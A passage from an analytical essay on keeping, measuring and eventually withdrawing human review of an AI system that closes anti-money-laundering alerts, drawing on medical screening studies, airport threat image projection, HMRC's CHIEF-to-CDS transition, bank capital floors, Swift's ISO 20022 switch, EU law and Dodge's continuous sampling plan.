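| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's result after AI differed significantly from its result before. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth afterwards were 0.93 times their odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, compared with 0.69 times in the Polish study. The Norwegian trial therefore makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. It is weaker evidence about the inexperienced doctors, because some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

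Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. The loss may therefore be temporary. In that case, a bank's analysts could recover their skill and take over again if the AI system failed, at least after months of overlap instead of many years. During the overlap, though, they might still do worse on the alerts they check without the AI system, because they would be using it on other alerts, as the Polish doctors were on other patients.

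The Polish figures also show how an overlap can distort the comparison it is supposed to provide. After the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients with it and 22.4 per cent without it, so the AI appeared to help. But the rate before it arrived was 28.4 per cent, so the AI brought no gain over the earlier rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI for this reason. A bank could make the same mistake if it compared its AI system with analysts who had already worked beside it for two years. It should test the analysts before the system arrives and keep the results.

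### What a quiet log can hide

As the AI system improves, the analyst sees fewer errors and has more reason to trust it, so these effects will probably lower her catch rate. The table shows possible explanations for a fall in reversals from two a day to about one a week. The numbers are invented, and each row covers 20 working days, or 4,000 closures.

| | Errors by the AI system | Catch rate | Reversals in the log | Errors missed |
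|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 80 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| A year later, if only the AI system changed | 8 | 50% | 4 | 4 |
| A year later, if both changed | 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 |
| A year later, if only the analyst changed | 80 | 5% | 4 | 76 |

The log is identical in the last three rows. A manager who assumes that the catch rate is still 50 per cent will think the AI system now makes eight errors a month, when it could be making 20 or 80. If both the error rate and the catch rate have changed, the bank is still better off than at the start, because missed errors have fallen from 40 to 16. But it has overestimated the improvement and may end the review as a result.

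Reversals can also fall to zero without anyone doing anything wrong. The analyst may read every reason conscientiously and still be less likely to notice a false one, and her managers can't correct this by telling her to concentrate.

### Protection on paper

A weak review can do harm even if it costs little, because other people rely on it. The policy researcher Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Many policies let governments use an algorithm as long as a person has some oversight of the final decision. Legislators assume that this person will prevent harm, but Green argues that nobody has thoroughly examined whether the policies work. If people can't oversee the algorithm as intended, the requirement makes the algorithm look acceptable and reduces scrutiny of it without fixing its faults.

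The same could happen at a bank. Suppose a director asks why the bank trusts an AI system with money-laundering alerts, and the project team replies that an analyst confirms every decision to close an alert. The director doesn't ask for further tests. If the analyst catches only one in 20 of the system's errors, the bank might have been safer without her, because the director would have insisted on better evidence about the system.

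Green's objection depends on people believing that the review works when it doesn't. It is much weaker against a bank that has measured a catch rate of 20 per cent and told its board, because the directors can then decide whether that is enough. It also doesn't show that human review must fail. A bank can answer that it will design the review to keep the analyst alert and independent, but it then needs evidence that the design does this.

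### Planted errors

For years, airports have tested screeners with software called threat image projection. It inserts a stored image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener afterwards that the item was not real. Becker and colleagues say that many countries require this software. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

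Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each student searched 250 displays under ordinary conditions, a tenth of which contained a T. They searched another 250 with 50 extra trials added, and the computer showed them the right answer after each extra trial. Students found significantly more of the real Ts with the extra trials, and false alarms remained rare. They also spent about a quarter of a second longer on displays with no T before giving up.

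Most remedies have worked less well than this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts, in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and those also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues list other failures, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at. Requiring the bank's analyst to keep every alert open for at least three minutes would probably not help either.

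The benefit of planted targets was narrow, however. When students looked for both T and O, the improvement for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted that letter. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students were drawn to items that resembled the planted letter and did not inspect more items overall. An analyst who regularly sees planted closures with a missing second account may get better at noticing missing accounts and no better at anything else. The bank can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, but it should at least vary them and include real mistakes from its own past.

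The planted cases also have to be convincing. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that some of the threat images inserted into X-rays of bags look artificial, which could undermine the method. An analyst might similarly recognise an invented customer by an account history that is too short or too tidy.

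Planting errors at the desk would not cost much. Ten planted errors a day among 200 real closures would bring the share of wrong closures the analyst sees to almost 5 per cent, even if the AI system hardly ever erred. At $4 a review, they would cost $40 a day, and someone would have to spend time preparing them. They would also give the bank 200 test cases a month. If the analyst caught half of them, her true catch rate on errors of that kind would probably be between 43 and 57 per cent, and the bank could see whether it was falling from month to month. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends judging individual screeners only after combining enough results to make a large sample, and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners must find.

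The evidence that planted errors measure reviewers' performance is stronger than the evidence that they improve it. Becker and colleagues say only that the airport system might have a direct benefit. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved.

### Answering before the machine

Blind review deals with automation bias more directly, because the analyst can't follow a suggestion she hasn't seen. The evidence that it catches more errors is indirect. In Berger and colleagues' data, people usually kept a correct judgement when the advice was wrong, and some of them had answered before seeing any advice. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion as they read, and they usually gave a wrong rating when the suggestion was wrong. But the two studies measured different things in different tasks,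 so the difference between their results can't be used to estimate the effect of blind review.

People can also change a good first answer after seeing the machine's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as often said they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. Asking for a first answer didn't prevent these changes, but it left a record of them. At the bank, such a record would show how often the analyst had spotted a problem and then dropped it after seeing the AI system's answer.

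Blind review takes longer because the analyst works without the AI system's preparation. A bank that relies on the time this preparation saves would have time to review only a sample blind.

The bank could make suspicious cases less rare in the same sample by adding some alerts that the AI system passed on for investigation. It can mix these with the closed alerts because the analyst doesn't know what the system decided. If she reviewed 20 closures and five of these other alerts, three of which were suspicious, at least 12 per cent of her cases would be suspicious. Unlike planted errors, the added alerts would involve real customers, and the bank would have to investigate them anyway. No one has tested whether this would keep her alert to wrong closures.

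### Rotation and practice

The main argument for rotating reviewers is fatigue. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, reports that performance in tasks that require sustained attention to rare events often falls within the first 30 minutes. It also cites a study of airport screeners, based on their results with projected threats, that found a decline after ten minutes when the workload was high. These findings support frequent breaks, but they give little reason to replace the analyst every three months, since her successor would face the same rare errors and soon have the same reasons to trust the AI system.

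Moving analysts between kinds of work may do more to preserve their skills. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regularly switching the AI off and keeping separate records of how well people perform with and without it. An analyst could spend one day a week investigating new alerts from scratch, without seeing a recommendation. Van de Sande and colleagues do not say how much practice is enough, but the bank could compare her results on blind test cases before and after she starts this weekly practice.

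## Why temporary duplication becomes permanent

Suppose the analyst at the invented desk has gone 15 months without finding an error, and planted test cases show that she still catches half the errors in the cases she reviews. Her record meets even the stricter limit of one wrong closure in 10,000. The bank could now end the review, but it might easily keep it for years.

A temporary review may become permanent for several reasons. Nobody may have the job of ending it, or the person who does may fear blame if something goes wrong. The bank may expect its supervisor to object. The analyst may handle a few cases that the AI system can't, or other departments may have come to rely on her work. The law may also require a human decision. Each reason has a different remedy, and some are good reasons to keep a review permanently.

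### Nobody has to decide

Nobody has to decide to continue the review, and the analyst's salary is already in the annual budget. To end the review, somebody has to propose it, collect the evidence and persuade several departments to sign. The project team that installed the AI system would know how to do this, but it has probably moved on to another project. The analyst's manager, who runs the review, has no instructions about stopping it.

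If the bank never wrote an exit criterion, the manager has to invent one after seeing the results. Colleagues who would rather keep the review can then always ask for more evidence. They might want results from another Christmas season, and after that from a few months with the supplier's latest version. Each request is reasonable, but the requests can continue indefinitely.

An end date doesn't solve this if nothing happens when it arrives. If the plan ends the review on 30 June, the manager can move the date to December with one email. The next postponement is easier, because the first did no visible harm. The bank could instead let the funding expire on 30 June, so that anyone who wants to extend the review has to ask for more money and explain why. The PRA's advice to set triggers for model adjustments that last too long has a similar purpose.

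Automatic expiry could end a useful review because a busy manager missed a deadline. The bank can reduce this risk by naming an owner who must report the number of errors and the analyst's catch rate a month before the money runs out.

### Blame for removing a check

Even an owner with a clear criterion may apply a stricter one in practice. The break-even rule ends the review after 3L/k clean closures, where L is the loss per error and k is the cost per review. With a loss of $20,000 and a cost of $4, the bank needs 15,000 clean closures, or 75 working days.

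Now suppose the head of compliance makes the decision. If an error gets through after she ends the review, her name is on the approval, so she counts the full $20,000. Most of the cost of the analyst's time falls on other budgets, so she counts only a tenth of it, or 40 cents a review. The same rule then gives 3 × 20,000 ÷ 0.40, or 150,000 clean closures, which take 750 working days, about three years.

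| Share of the loss she feels | Share of the review cost she feels | Clean closures she demands | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 15,000 | 75 |
| All | A tenth | 150,000 | 750 |
| A tenth | All | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| A tenth | A tenth | 15,000 | 75 |

The shares are invented, and a bank would find it hard to measure the real ones. But the example shows how a careful person can keep a review going ten times as long as the bank would want without any mistake in her reasoning. The 150,000 reviews cost the bank $600,000, but she feels only $60,000 of that, which is the total the bank would have wanted to spend. If she felt none of the cost, no clean record would be long enough to persuade her to end the review.

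The third row describes the opposite problem. A project leader whose bonus depends on cutting staff costs may feel the whole cost of the review. If the police usually take a year to ask about a wrongly closed alert, she may also have left the bank before any losses appear. She would stop the review after eight days. Whether blame prolongs an overlap therefore depends on how the decision-maker's share of the loss compares with her share of the cost.

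The bank can bring the two shares closer together by charging the analyst's time to the budget of whoever decides whether to keep her. It can also have a committee approve the exit criterion beforehand, so that the committee is responsible for the choice of criterion and the head of compliance for applying it correctly. The head of compliance then has less reason to add a safety margin of her own, although she may still doubt that her colleagues will remember the arrangement after a scandal.

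### Criticism that may never come

Fear of the supervisor has a similar effect on the bank as a whole. If an examiner finds a wrong closure after the bank has ended its review, she can trace the error to that decision. She is much less likely to criticise a bank for reviewing too many closures.

Suppose the bank believes that one wrong closure in 100 would lead its supervisor to order repairs costing $1 million. This adds $10,000 to the expected loss from each error, and the clean run has to grow from 15,000 closures to 22,500. If the bank puts the chance at one in ten, the run grows to 90,000 closures, or 450 working days. The length of the review then depends mainly on the bank's guess about how often the supervisor would order repairs.

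The bank also has little chance to correct the guess, because it won't find out whether its supervisor would accept an end to the review unless it tries to stop. It may look at what other banks do, but they may be keeping their own reviews for the same reason. A supervisor could help by publishing examples of cases where it accepted the end of a review. When the bank associations asked for phase-out periods for legacy systems, they were partly trying to replace such guesses with a rule.

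### Cases and processes that still need the old system

An old control may also be the only one that handles certain cases. Suppose the AI system can't read the handwritten accounts that some charities send, which affects one alert a day. The bank needs a person to review that alert, but this doesn't justify paying her to check the other 199.

When the old control is a person, the bank can easily separate the cases by sending her only the charities. Old software is harder to scale down because its licence, support contract and specialist staff cost nearly as much for 100 cases as for 100,000. Each remaining case therefore becomes more expensive as the others move to the new system. The organisation then has to add the missing function to the new system, find a workaround, or keep paying for the old software.

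Other processes can also come to depend on the overlap. The supplier might use the analyst's verdicts to retrain the AI system, internal audit might take its samples from her log, and new staff might learn the job by sitting beside her. The review was not set up for these uses, but ending it would now disrupt all of them. Such uses tend to accumulate, so a long overlap is often harder to end than a short one.

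### Two British customs systems

HMRC, the UK tax authority, ran into both problems when it replaced its customs software. Importers and exporters declared their goods through CHIEF (Customs Handling of Import and Export Freight), which was about 20 years old when HMRC began work on a successor in 2013–14. New EU customs rules required changes that would have been slow and expensive to make in CHIEF. HMRC planned to start moving traders to the new Customs Declaration Service (CDS) in August 2018 and to finish by January 2019.

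HMRC always intended to run CHIEF alongside the new system, CDS, during the move and for a time afterwards. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, noted in *The Customs Declaration Service* (2018) that this would let traders go back to CHIEF if CDS failed, but that some might stay on CHIEF longer than necessary and delay the whole move. At the time, HMRC expected CDS to start with only 44 per cent of its functions. It planned to add exports in December 2018, which would have left exporters one month to switch.

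Britain's departure from the EU then made the old system more important. HMRC estimated that customs declarations might rise from 55 million a year to 255 million if the UK left without a deal. It set aside £8.7 million to enlarge CHIEF in case CDS wasn't ready. The companies that build traders' connections to the customs systems also had to prepare for a no-deal exit, and they put that work ahead of the move to CDS.

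By mid-October 2021, only 42 of about 5,000 users had moved from CHIEF to CDS, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK border* (2021). That count excludes trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, all of which already went through CDS. For the rest of the UK's trade, CHIEF handled 48 million declarations between January and August 2021, while CDS handled fewer than a million. HMRC had extended its contract with Fujitsu, which provided CHIEF, by five years at £17 million a year, or about £3,400 a year for each user.

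A separate programme, with approval to spend £45.2 million in 2020/21, made the changes needed to run both systems. In HMRC's *Accounting Officer Assessment Summary* (2021), the department's chief executive said the dual running would last for "an interim period" and gave no end date. HMRC did announce dates elsewhere but moved them several times.

| When HMRC announced the date | Planned end |
|---|---|
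| By 2017 | All traders on CDS by January 2019 |
| August 2021 | Imports in September 2022, exports in March 2023 |
| Before August 2023 | Exports on 30 November 2023 |
| August 2023 | Exports on 30 March 2024 for most businesses |
| March 2024 | All declarations on 4 June 2024 |

Imports moved on time under the 2021 plan. Exports took longer, partly because CDS lacked some functions and older systems were still connected to CHIEF. The National Audit Office expected CDS to need workarounds for some rare declarations, such as imports of composite goods containing alcohol and mineral oils. HMRC (2023) counted more than 90 systems associated with CHIEF, and its closure plan covered both CHIEF and the systems that supported it. In August 2023, HMRC kept the November deadline only for selected businesses with many declarations and gave everyone else four more months (ICAEW, *HMRC announces phased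 approach to CDS export migration*, 2023).

HMRC enforced the last date more strictly. In an email to traders, HMRC (2024) offered one-month exceptions only to exporters who could not move because of a fault in HMRC's systems. CHIEF received its last new declarations in July 2024, five and a half years after the original target. HMRC finished shutting it down that December, according to HMRC's *Single Customs Platform Programme* (2025). Support for CHIEF's hardware and software was due to end in June 2025, so postponing the closure much further would have been a serious risk.

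The delay had at least some practical justification. In 2018, the National Audit Office said the plan to run both systems helped reduce the risk to trade. HMRC says dual running let traders move at their own pace and minimised disruption. If HMRC had closed CHIEF in January 2019, exporters would have had a month to adopt functions it had only just released.

But traders had little reason to hurry, because HMRC was paying to keep CHIEF open for them. HMRC also spent money on enlarging CHIEF, which made the next postponement safer. It finally closed CHIEF before CDS was complete. In early 2025, 67 planned items remained, and HMRC expected to spend about £185 million more on CDS. The overlap would have lasted even longer if HMRC had waited for the new system to do everything.

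### A temporary floor under bank capital

Sometimes an institution keeps an old control because it has found a new reason for it. In 2008, for example, a rule took effect that allowed large US banks to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Regulators worried that requirements would fall too quickly, so they planned three transitional periods after the parallel run, in which a bank's requirement could not fall below 95, then 90, then 85 per cent of what the old calculation gave.

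The bank in the earlier example needed $48 billion of capital under the general rules and $40 billion under its models. The floors would have kept its requirement at $45.6 billion in the first period, $43.2 billion in the second and $40.8 billion in the third. After that, the floor would have ended and the bank could have held $40 billion.

Congress removed that ending in 2010, after the financial crisis. Section 171 of the Dodd-Frank Act, known as the Collins Amendment, made the generally applicable requirement a permanent minimum for large banks. Regulators replaced the transitional floors with this permanent one in 2011. No bank finished its parallel run until 2014, so the permanent floor was in place before any bank could use the temporary ones. The bank in the example would have to hold at least $48 billion for as long as the law stood, because its models could now raise the requirement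 but not lower it.

The international rules followed a similar course. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for banks around the world, had planned a floor that would fall to 80 per cent of the old requirement and could lapse after 2009. In July 2009 the committee decided to keep it. In December 2017 it agreed on a lasting successor, the output floor. Under this rule, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the figure calculated with the standardised approaches, however low the risk calculated with its own models. The committee planned to phase this in between 2022 and 2027, then moved both dates back a year because of the pandemic.

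If the standardised approaches gave the example bank $600 billion of risk-weighted assets, the output floor would be $435 billion. The bank's models give $500 billion, so the floor would make no difference. It would matter only if the models' total were more than 27.5 per cent below the standardised total. This is a much looser check than the American floor, and it leaves banks some reward for measuring their risks carefully.

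The original floors were meant to prevent a sudden fall in capital while banks changed systems, so their purpose would have ended with the change. The later floors protect against models that underestimate risk, and against different banks' models producing very different estimates for similar loans. Those dangers remain after a few successful years, because a bank's models can look accurate throughout a boom and fail in the next recession.

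Legislators and regulators decided to keep the capital floors, so the floors are not simply a temporary measure that nobody managed to remove. The Basel Committee also changed the comparison, basing the output floor on revised standardised approaches instead of the rules from before the switch. A bank that decides to keep human review permanently should likewise ask whether the review it designed for the transition is still the right one.

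### An overlap that ended on its date

Swift, a cooperative that carries payment messages for more than 11,500 banks and other organisations, ended an overlap between two message formats on the planned date. Its members had long sent cross-border payment instructions in a format called MT. In 2018 they chose to replace it with ISO 20022, which carries more information in clearly separated fields. Both formats were in use from March 2023 until 22 November 2025, according to Swift's *Global financial community completes switch to ISO 20022* (2025). Two days after the overlap ended, 97 per cent of payment instructions were in the new format.

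Swift had delayed the start twice. It first moved the start from November 2021 to the end of 2022, but Finextra's *Swift delays ISO 20022 cross border payments migration* reports that it left the final deadline in 2025 unchanged. In October 2022, after the European Central Bank had delayed its own change of format, Swift (2022) agreed to start in March 2023. The delays shortened the overlap from about four years to 32 months. HMRC's delays lengthened its overlap because they moved the end.

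Swift also decided in advance what would happen to banks that weren't ready. It now rejects some of the old message types outright. It converts the most important ones, including ordinary customer payments, into the new format before delivering them. Swift describes this conversion as a short-term measure and openly lists the disincentives it has attached to it:

- Since 1 January 2026, the sender has paid for each month's converted messages according to their volume, and Swift may raise the charges.
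- Each converted message carries a flag, so the recipient can see that the sender still uses the old format.
- Some messages fail extra checks before conversion, and the sender has to deal with them.
- Converted messages lack the detailed information that the new format can carry.

A bank can't opt out of conversion, so the only way to avoid the charge is to stop sending the old messages. Banks that switch late therefore pay much of the cost of their delay. The invented bank could do the same by charging its head of compliance the full $4 for every review she chose to keep. She would then demand 15,000 clean closures instead of 150,000.

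The success has limits. The 97 per cent refers to messages, not banks, so a few large banks that were ready could account for most of it even if many small ones weren't. Finance Magnates' *SWIFT ISO 20022 Cutover* argues that many institutions that got through the change are still not prepared to use the richer data. The conversion service is itself a smaller overlap, and Swift gave no end date for it in its published answers to members, promising a plan in the second quarter of 2026. Deadlines for other messages have also moved. *ISO 20022 in bytes for payments*, published by Swift, reports that Swift postponed a requirement for payment-cancellation messages from November 2026 to November 2027 after members asked for changes.

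Swift's decision was also easier than the bank's because Swift was replacing a format. The old format did not catch errors that the new one would miss, whereas the bank would be giving up a check. Swift's example is useful for dealing with people who delay because they lose little by waiting, but it doesn't help the bank judge whether its AI system is accurate enough to work alone.

### When a second check is worth keeping

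A review that still catches enough errors to justify its cost should continue, even if the bank introduced it as temporary. Suppose the AI system settles at one wrong closure in 1,000 and the analyst catches half of these errors. She stops one error every 2,000 closures, or every ten working days. Those 2,000 reviews cost $8,000, and the error would have cost $20,000. As long as these figures hold, the bank has no financial reason to end the review.

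The review left over from the transition may not be the best one to make permanent, because a permanent check is most useful when it fails in different circumstances from the system it checks. Suppose the analyst reads the AI system's notes and catches eight errors a month, but other controls would have caught seven of them. A colleague who compares closed alerts with reports from branch staff catches only six, but other controls would have missed five of them. If the two reviews cost the same and the errors are equally serious, the bank should keep the colleague's review.

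The capital floor is a different kind of check because it limits the damage from mistakes in a bank's model that nobody has found. Requiring a person to approve closing any alert above a certain amount would limit the AI system's losses in the same way, and would still be worth doing after a long clean record.

The bank still needs to measure a check after making it permanent. Green's criticism of human oversight applies especially to a permanent review, because people will rely on it for longer. The bank should test the analyst with planted errors for as long as it keeps her, and occasionally compare her review with other uses of the same money.

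### When the law requires a person

Some laws require human involvement for reasons unrelated to a transition. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. If the exception rests on a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

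Under those exceptions, an organisation need not have a person review every decision beforehand and could let automated decisions stand unless someone asks for human intervention. A bank that has an employee check thousands of automated decisions "because of the GDPR" may therefore be doing more than the law requires. But if the employee only confirms the system's decisions, the bank may still fall short of the law. European data protection authorities have said in their guidelines that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by adding token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

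Article 22 of the GDPR probably has little bearing on the analyst's review of closed alerts. When the AI system closes an alert as harmless, the customer carries on as before, so the closure is unlikely to affect the customer significantly. Article 22 would matter much more if the bank let the system freeze accounts on its own. The analyst's review is meant to protect other people from a customer the bank should have reported, and a bank could fully meet the GDPR's aim of protecting customers from harmful decisions about them while leaving those other people unprotected.

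Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it. The law's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems that form part of regulated products.

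Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output either. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other systems, an organisation could end case-by-case review and keep people who monitor the system and can intervene. It would have to show that they could do both effectively, which would be difficult if they no longer looked at any cases.

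A 2026 California law covers dismissals that employers leave to AI alone. Dismissal shows why some people value human review for its own sake. A worker who loses her job may want someone to hear her explanation, give reasons and take responsibility for the decision. Telling her that the AI system makes fewer mistakes than human managers, say, one in 10,000 dismissals, doesn't answer her complaint.

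An employer can't use the break-even rule to decide when to end that kind of review, because the rule counts only the errors a reviewer prevents. If people are owed a hearing, they are owed it even when the machine was right. The employer can still check whether the hearing is real. It should look at whether the reviewer has time to consider the worker's account and can change the outcome, and whether the worker knows how to reach her, rather than at the catch rate the bank uses.

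## Withdrawing review in stages, and what happened when it was withdrawn

A bank that decides to end its review can do so in stages. The analyst in the invented example could go from reading all 200 closures to reading only the riskier ones, then a random sample, and finally a batch every few months. Each stage saves some of her time but makes the bank less able to notice mistakes. The bank therefore needs reinstatement triggers, which are conditions set in advance for bringing back full review.

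### What the bank gives up at each stage

| Stage | What the bank gives up | What it can still observe | What should bring back fuller review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every closure | Nothing | Every error the analyst notices | Review is already complete |
| Review by risk class: higher-risk closures only | Protection against errors in the low-risk closures | Errors among the higher-risk closures, and how many alerts fall into each class | Any report of a wrong low-risk closure, or a sudden shift of alerts into the low-risk class |
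| Sampling review: a random 20 closures a day | Protection against errors in the other 180 | The system's overall error rate, after allowing for the analyst's catch rate | An error in the sample |
| Periodic audit: a random batch each quarter | Early warning between audits | A rough error rate for the past quarter | A failed audit, a complaint, or a new version of the AI model |

Suppose the AI system gets 10 of every 10,000 closures wrong, and eight of those errors are among the 4,000 closures the bank classes as higher risk. The analyst catches half of the errors she reads. Reading the 4,000 costs $16,000 at $4 a review and stops four errors, which would have cost the bank $80,000. Reading the other 6,000 costs $24,000 and stops one error, which saves only $20,000, so the bank can reasonably stop reading them. One in 500 of the closures the analyst reads would then contain an error, instead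 of one in 1,000, which may make errors a little easier for her to notice.

This saving depends on sorting the alerts correctly. If the AI system assigns the risk class itself, it may overlook a customer's second account and therefore rate the alert as low risk. The bank can avoid this by sorting on facts that need no judgement, such as the amount or the type of customer. It should also keep reading a few low-risk closures at random, because otherwise it would not learn if a larger share of the errors came from them.

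Sampling mainly delays the bank's discovery of errors. Suppose the supplier updates the AI model and the error rate rises to one in 100, or two wrong closures a day. If the analyst reviews every closure, she notices the first error after a day on average, and by then she has missed one other. If she reviews only 20 closures a day, she takes ten days on average, and by then 19 wrong closures have taken effect.

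An audit is slower still. If the update arrives at the start of a quarter, about 126 wrong closures take effect before the bank draws its batch. A random batch of 300 would contain about three of them, and the analyst has a 22 per cent chance of noticing none. Even if the analyst notices no errors in the 300, the rule of three rules out only a rate of noticed errors above one in 100. An audit of that size can show that a system has become much worse, but it can't confirm that the error rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

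The bank therefore also needs triggers that don't depend on anyone finding an error. It could return to full review whenever the supplier changes the model, a payment feed is incomplete, or the analyst's catch rate on planted errors falls below a set figure. It could also track the share of alerts the AI system closes. If that share is normally about 90 per cent and reaches 97 per cent one week, the bank can bring back full review while someone finds out why. The explanation may be harmless, but a few days of unnecessary review are a much smaller problem than the 19 wrong closures.

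### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

In 1943 the quality-control engineer H. F. Dodge published a rule for moving between full checking and sampling. He wrote it for factories where goods come off a production line one after another. Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, describes its purpose as keeping the percentage of defective goods that get through down to a low figure chosen beforehand. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets out the steps, which would look like this at the desk:

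1. Review every closure until i closures in a row are correct.
2. Then review only a fraction f of closures, chosen at random.
3. On finding an error, go back to step 1.

If the AI system's error rate is p, the average share of closures that the analyst reviews over the long run is:

f ÷ [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ]

The term (1 − p)ⁱ is the chance of getting i correct closures in a row. Suppose i is 100, f is one-tenth and p is 1 per cent. The analyst then needs an average of 173 closures to complete a clean run of 100. Sampling then lasts for an average of 1,000 closures, of which she reads 100, before she finds an error. On average, she reads 273 closures out of 1,173, or 23 per cent.

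The plan automatically becomes stricter as the AI system gets worse. The table uses the same i and f, and assumes that the bank corrects every error the analyst finds.

| Error rate of the AI system | Share reviewed if she catches every error | Share of all closures that are wrong and get through | Share reviewed if she catches half | Share of all closures that are wrong and get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
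| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% | 15% | 0.92% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 58% | 3.5% |

With a perfect reviewer, fewer wrong closures get through at an error rate of 5 per cent than at 1 per cent, because at 5 per cent the analyst goes back to reviewing almost everything. The worst steady error rate is about 2 per cent, at which 1.1 per cent of closures are wrong and get through. The bank can therefore promise that limit without knowing how good its system is.

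That limit disappears if the reviewer is imperfect. If the analyst catches only half the errors, she returns to full review less often, and when she does return she still misses half. At an error rate of 5 per cent, 14 times as many wrong closures get through as with a perfect reviewer, and the figure keeps rising as the system gets worse. If she also wrongly reverses one correct closure in 100, the plan requires her to review 23 per cent of closures even when the AI system makes no mistakes.

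Dodge also assumed that the process was in statistical control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as every item having the same chance of a defect, independently of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption, but the limit can be much looser. Suppose the AI system gets 100 closures right, then gets everything wrong as soon as sampling starts. On average, nine wrong closures get through before the analyst reads one and returns to full review. If this pattern repeats, about 8 per cent of all closures are errors that get through, compared with at most 1.1 per cent under Dodge's assumption.

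That pattern is unlikely to arise by chance, but a similar one could occur if a supplier's update arrived soon after the bank moved to sampling. This is another reason to make any update a trigger.

The values in the table are also too loose for the bank, which wants no more than one wrong closure in 10,000. If it kept f at one-tenth, it would need i to be about 11,000, or 55 working days of clean closures. That is much shorter than the 150 days the bank needed to show that the system's own error rate was below one in 10,000, because Dodge's plan limits only the average rate of errors that get through, partly by returning to full review whenever the analyst finds one. A system that was wrong on one closure in 1,000 would practically never leave full review. But if the analyst caught only half the errors, about five wrong closures in every 10,000 closures would still get through, five times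 the bank's limit.

One trivial mistake would also require the bank to do at least another 55 days of full review. Derman and colleagues proposed changes to what happens when an inspector finds a defect during sampling, and Mikami proposed a plan with several levels of sampling. A bank could likewise send the analyst back to full review after a serious error but only double her sample after a minor one. It would have to calculate the new limit before relying on it, since the formula above covers only the original plan.

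### Cervical smears that nobody reads

A cervical smear, or Pap smear, is a sample of cells on a glass slide. A technician searches the slide under a microscope for cancer or changes that may lead to it. In 1998, US regulators allowed laboratories to leave some of these slides to the AutoPap, a machine made by NeoPath.

The FDA had approved the AutoPap in September 1995 only for rechecking slides that people had already screened (The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*). NeoPath then asked for approval to use it for the first screening. In September 1996 an FDA advisory panel recommended against this and asked for prospective studies, which would compare the machine's review with the technicians' on new cases as they came in. NeoPath later submitted data from about 31,500 slides (Citeline's *In Brief*). At a second meeting the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions (The Gray Sheet's *NeoPath AutoPap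 Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*), and the FDA approved the new use in May 1998.

Oncology News International's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening* describes a study of more than 25,000 patients' slides from five laboratories. The researchers used the machine as laboratories would in practice, and it produced fewer false negatives and false positives than the existing method. False negatives matter most because a woman with a missed abnormality may not have another smear for years.

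PubAnnotation reproduces the terms of a later approval, which extended the device to slides prepared by a different method. Of the slides it processes successfully, the machine identifies up to 25 per cent as needing no further review and at least 15 per cent for a second manual review. The laboratory therefore does no human reading of the first group and can spend some of the time saved on reading the second group twice.

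Nobody reads the slides that the machine passes, so this is withdrawal by risk class, close to what the bank has in mind. The trial gave regulators evidence before the change, but a laboratory collects little new evidence about those slides afterwards. If the machine began to miss a certain kind of abnormality, the laboratory might find out only when a patient fell ill. To reduce that risk, it could have technicians read a small random sample of the slides the machine passed.

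The FDA was still approving changes to the AutoPap's manufacture in 2016, so the product lasted, but that doesn't show how many laboratories used it to skip human review. Another manufacturer, Cytyc, sold an imaging system that assists the human screener by finding the areas of a slide most worth examining.

### One radiologist instead of two

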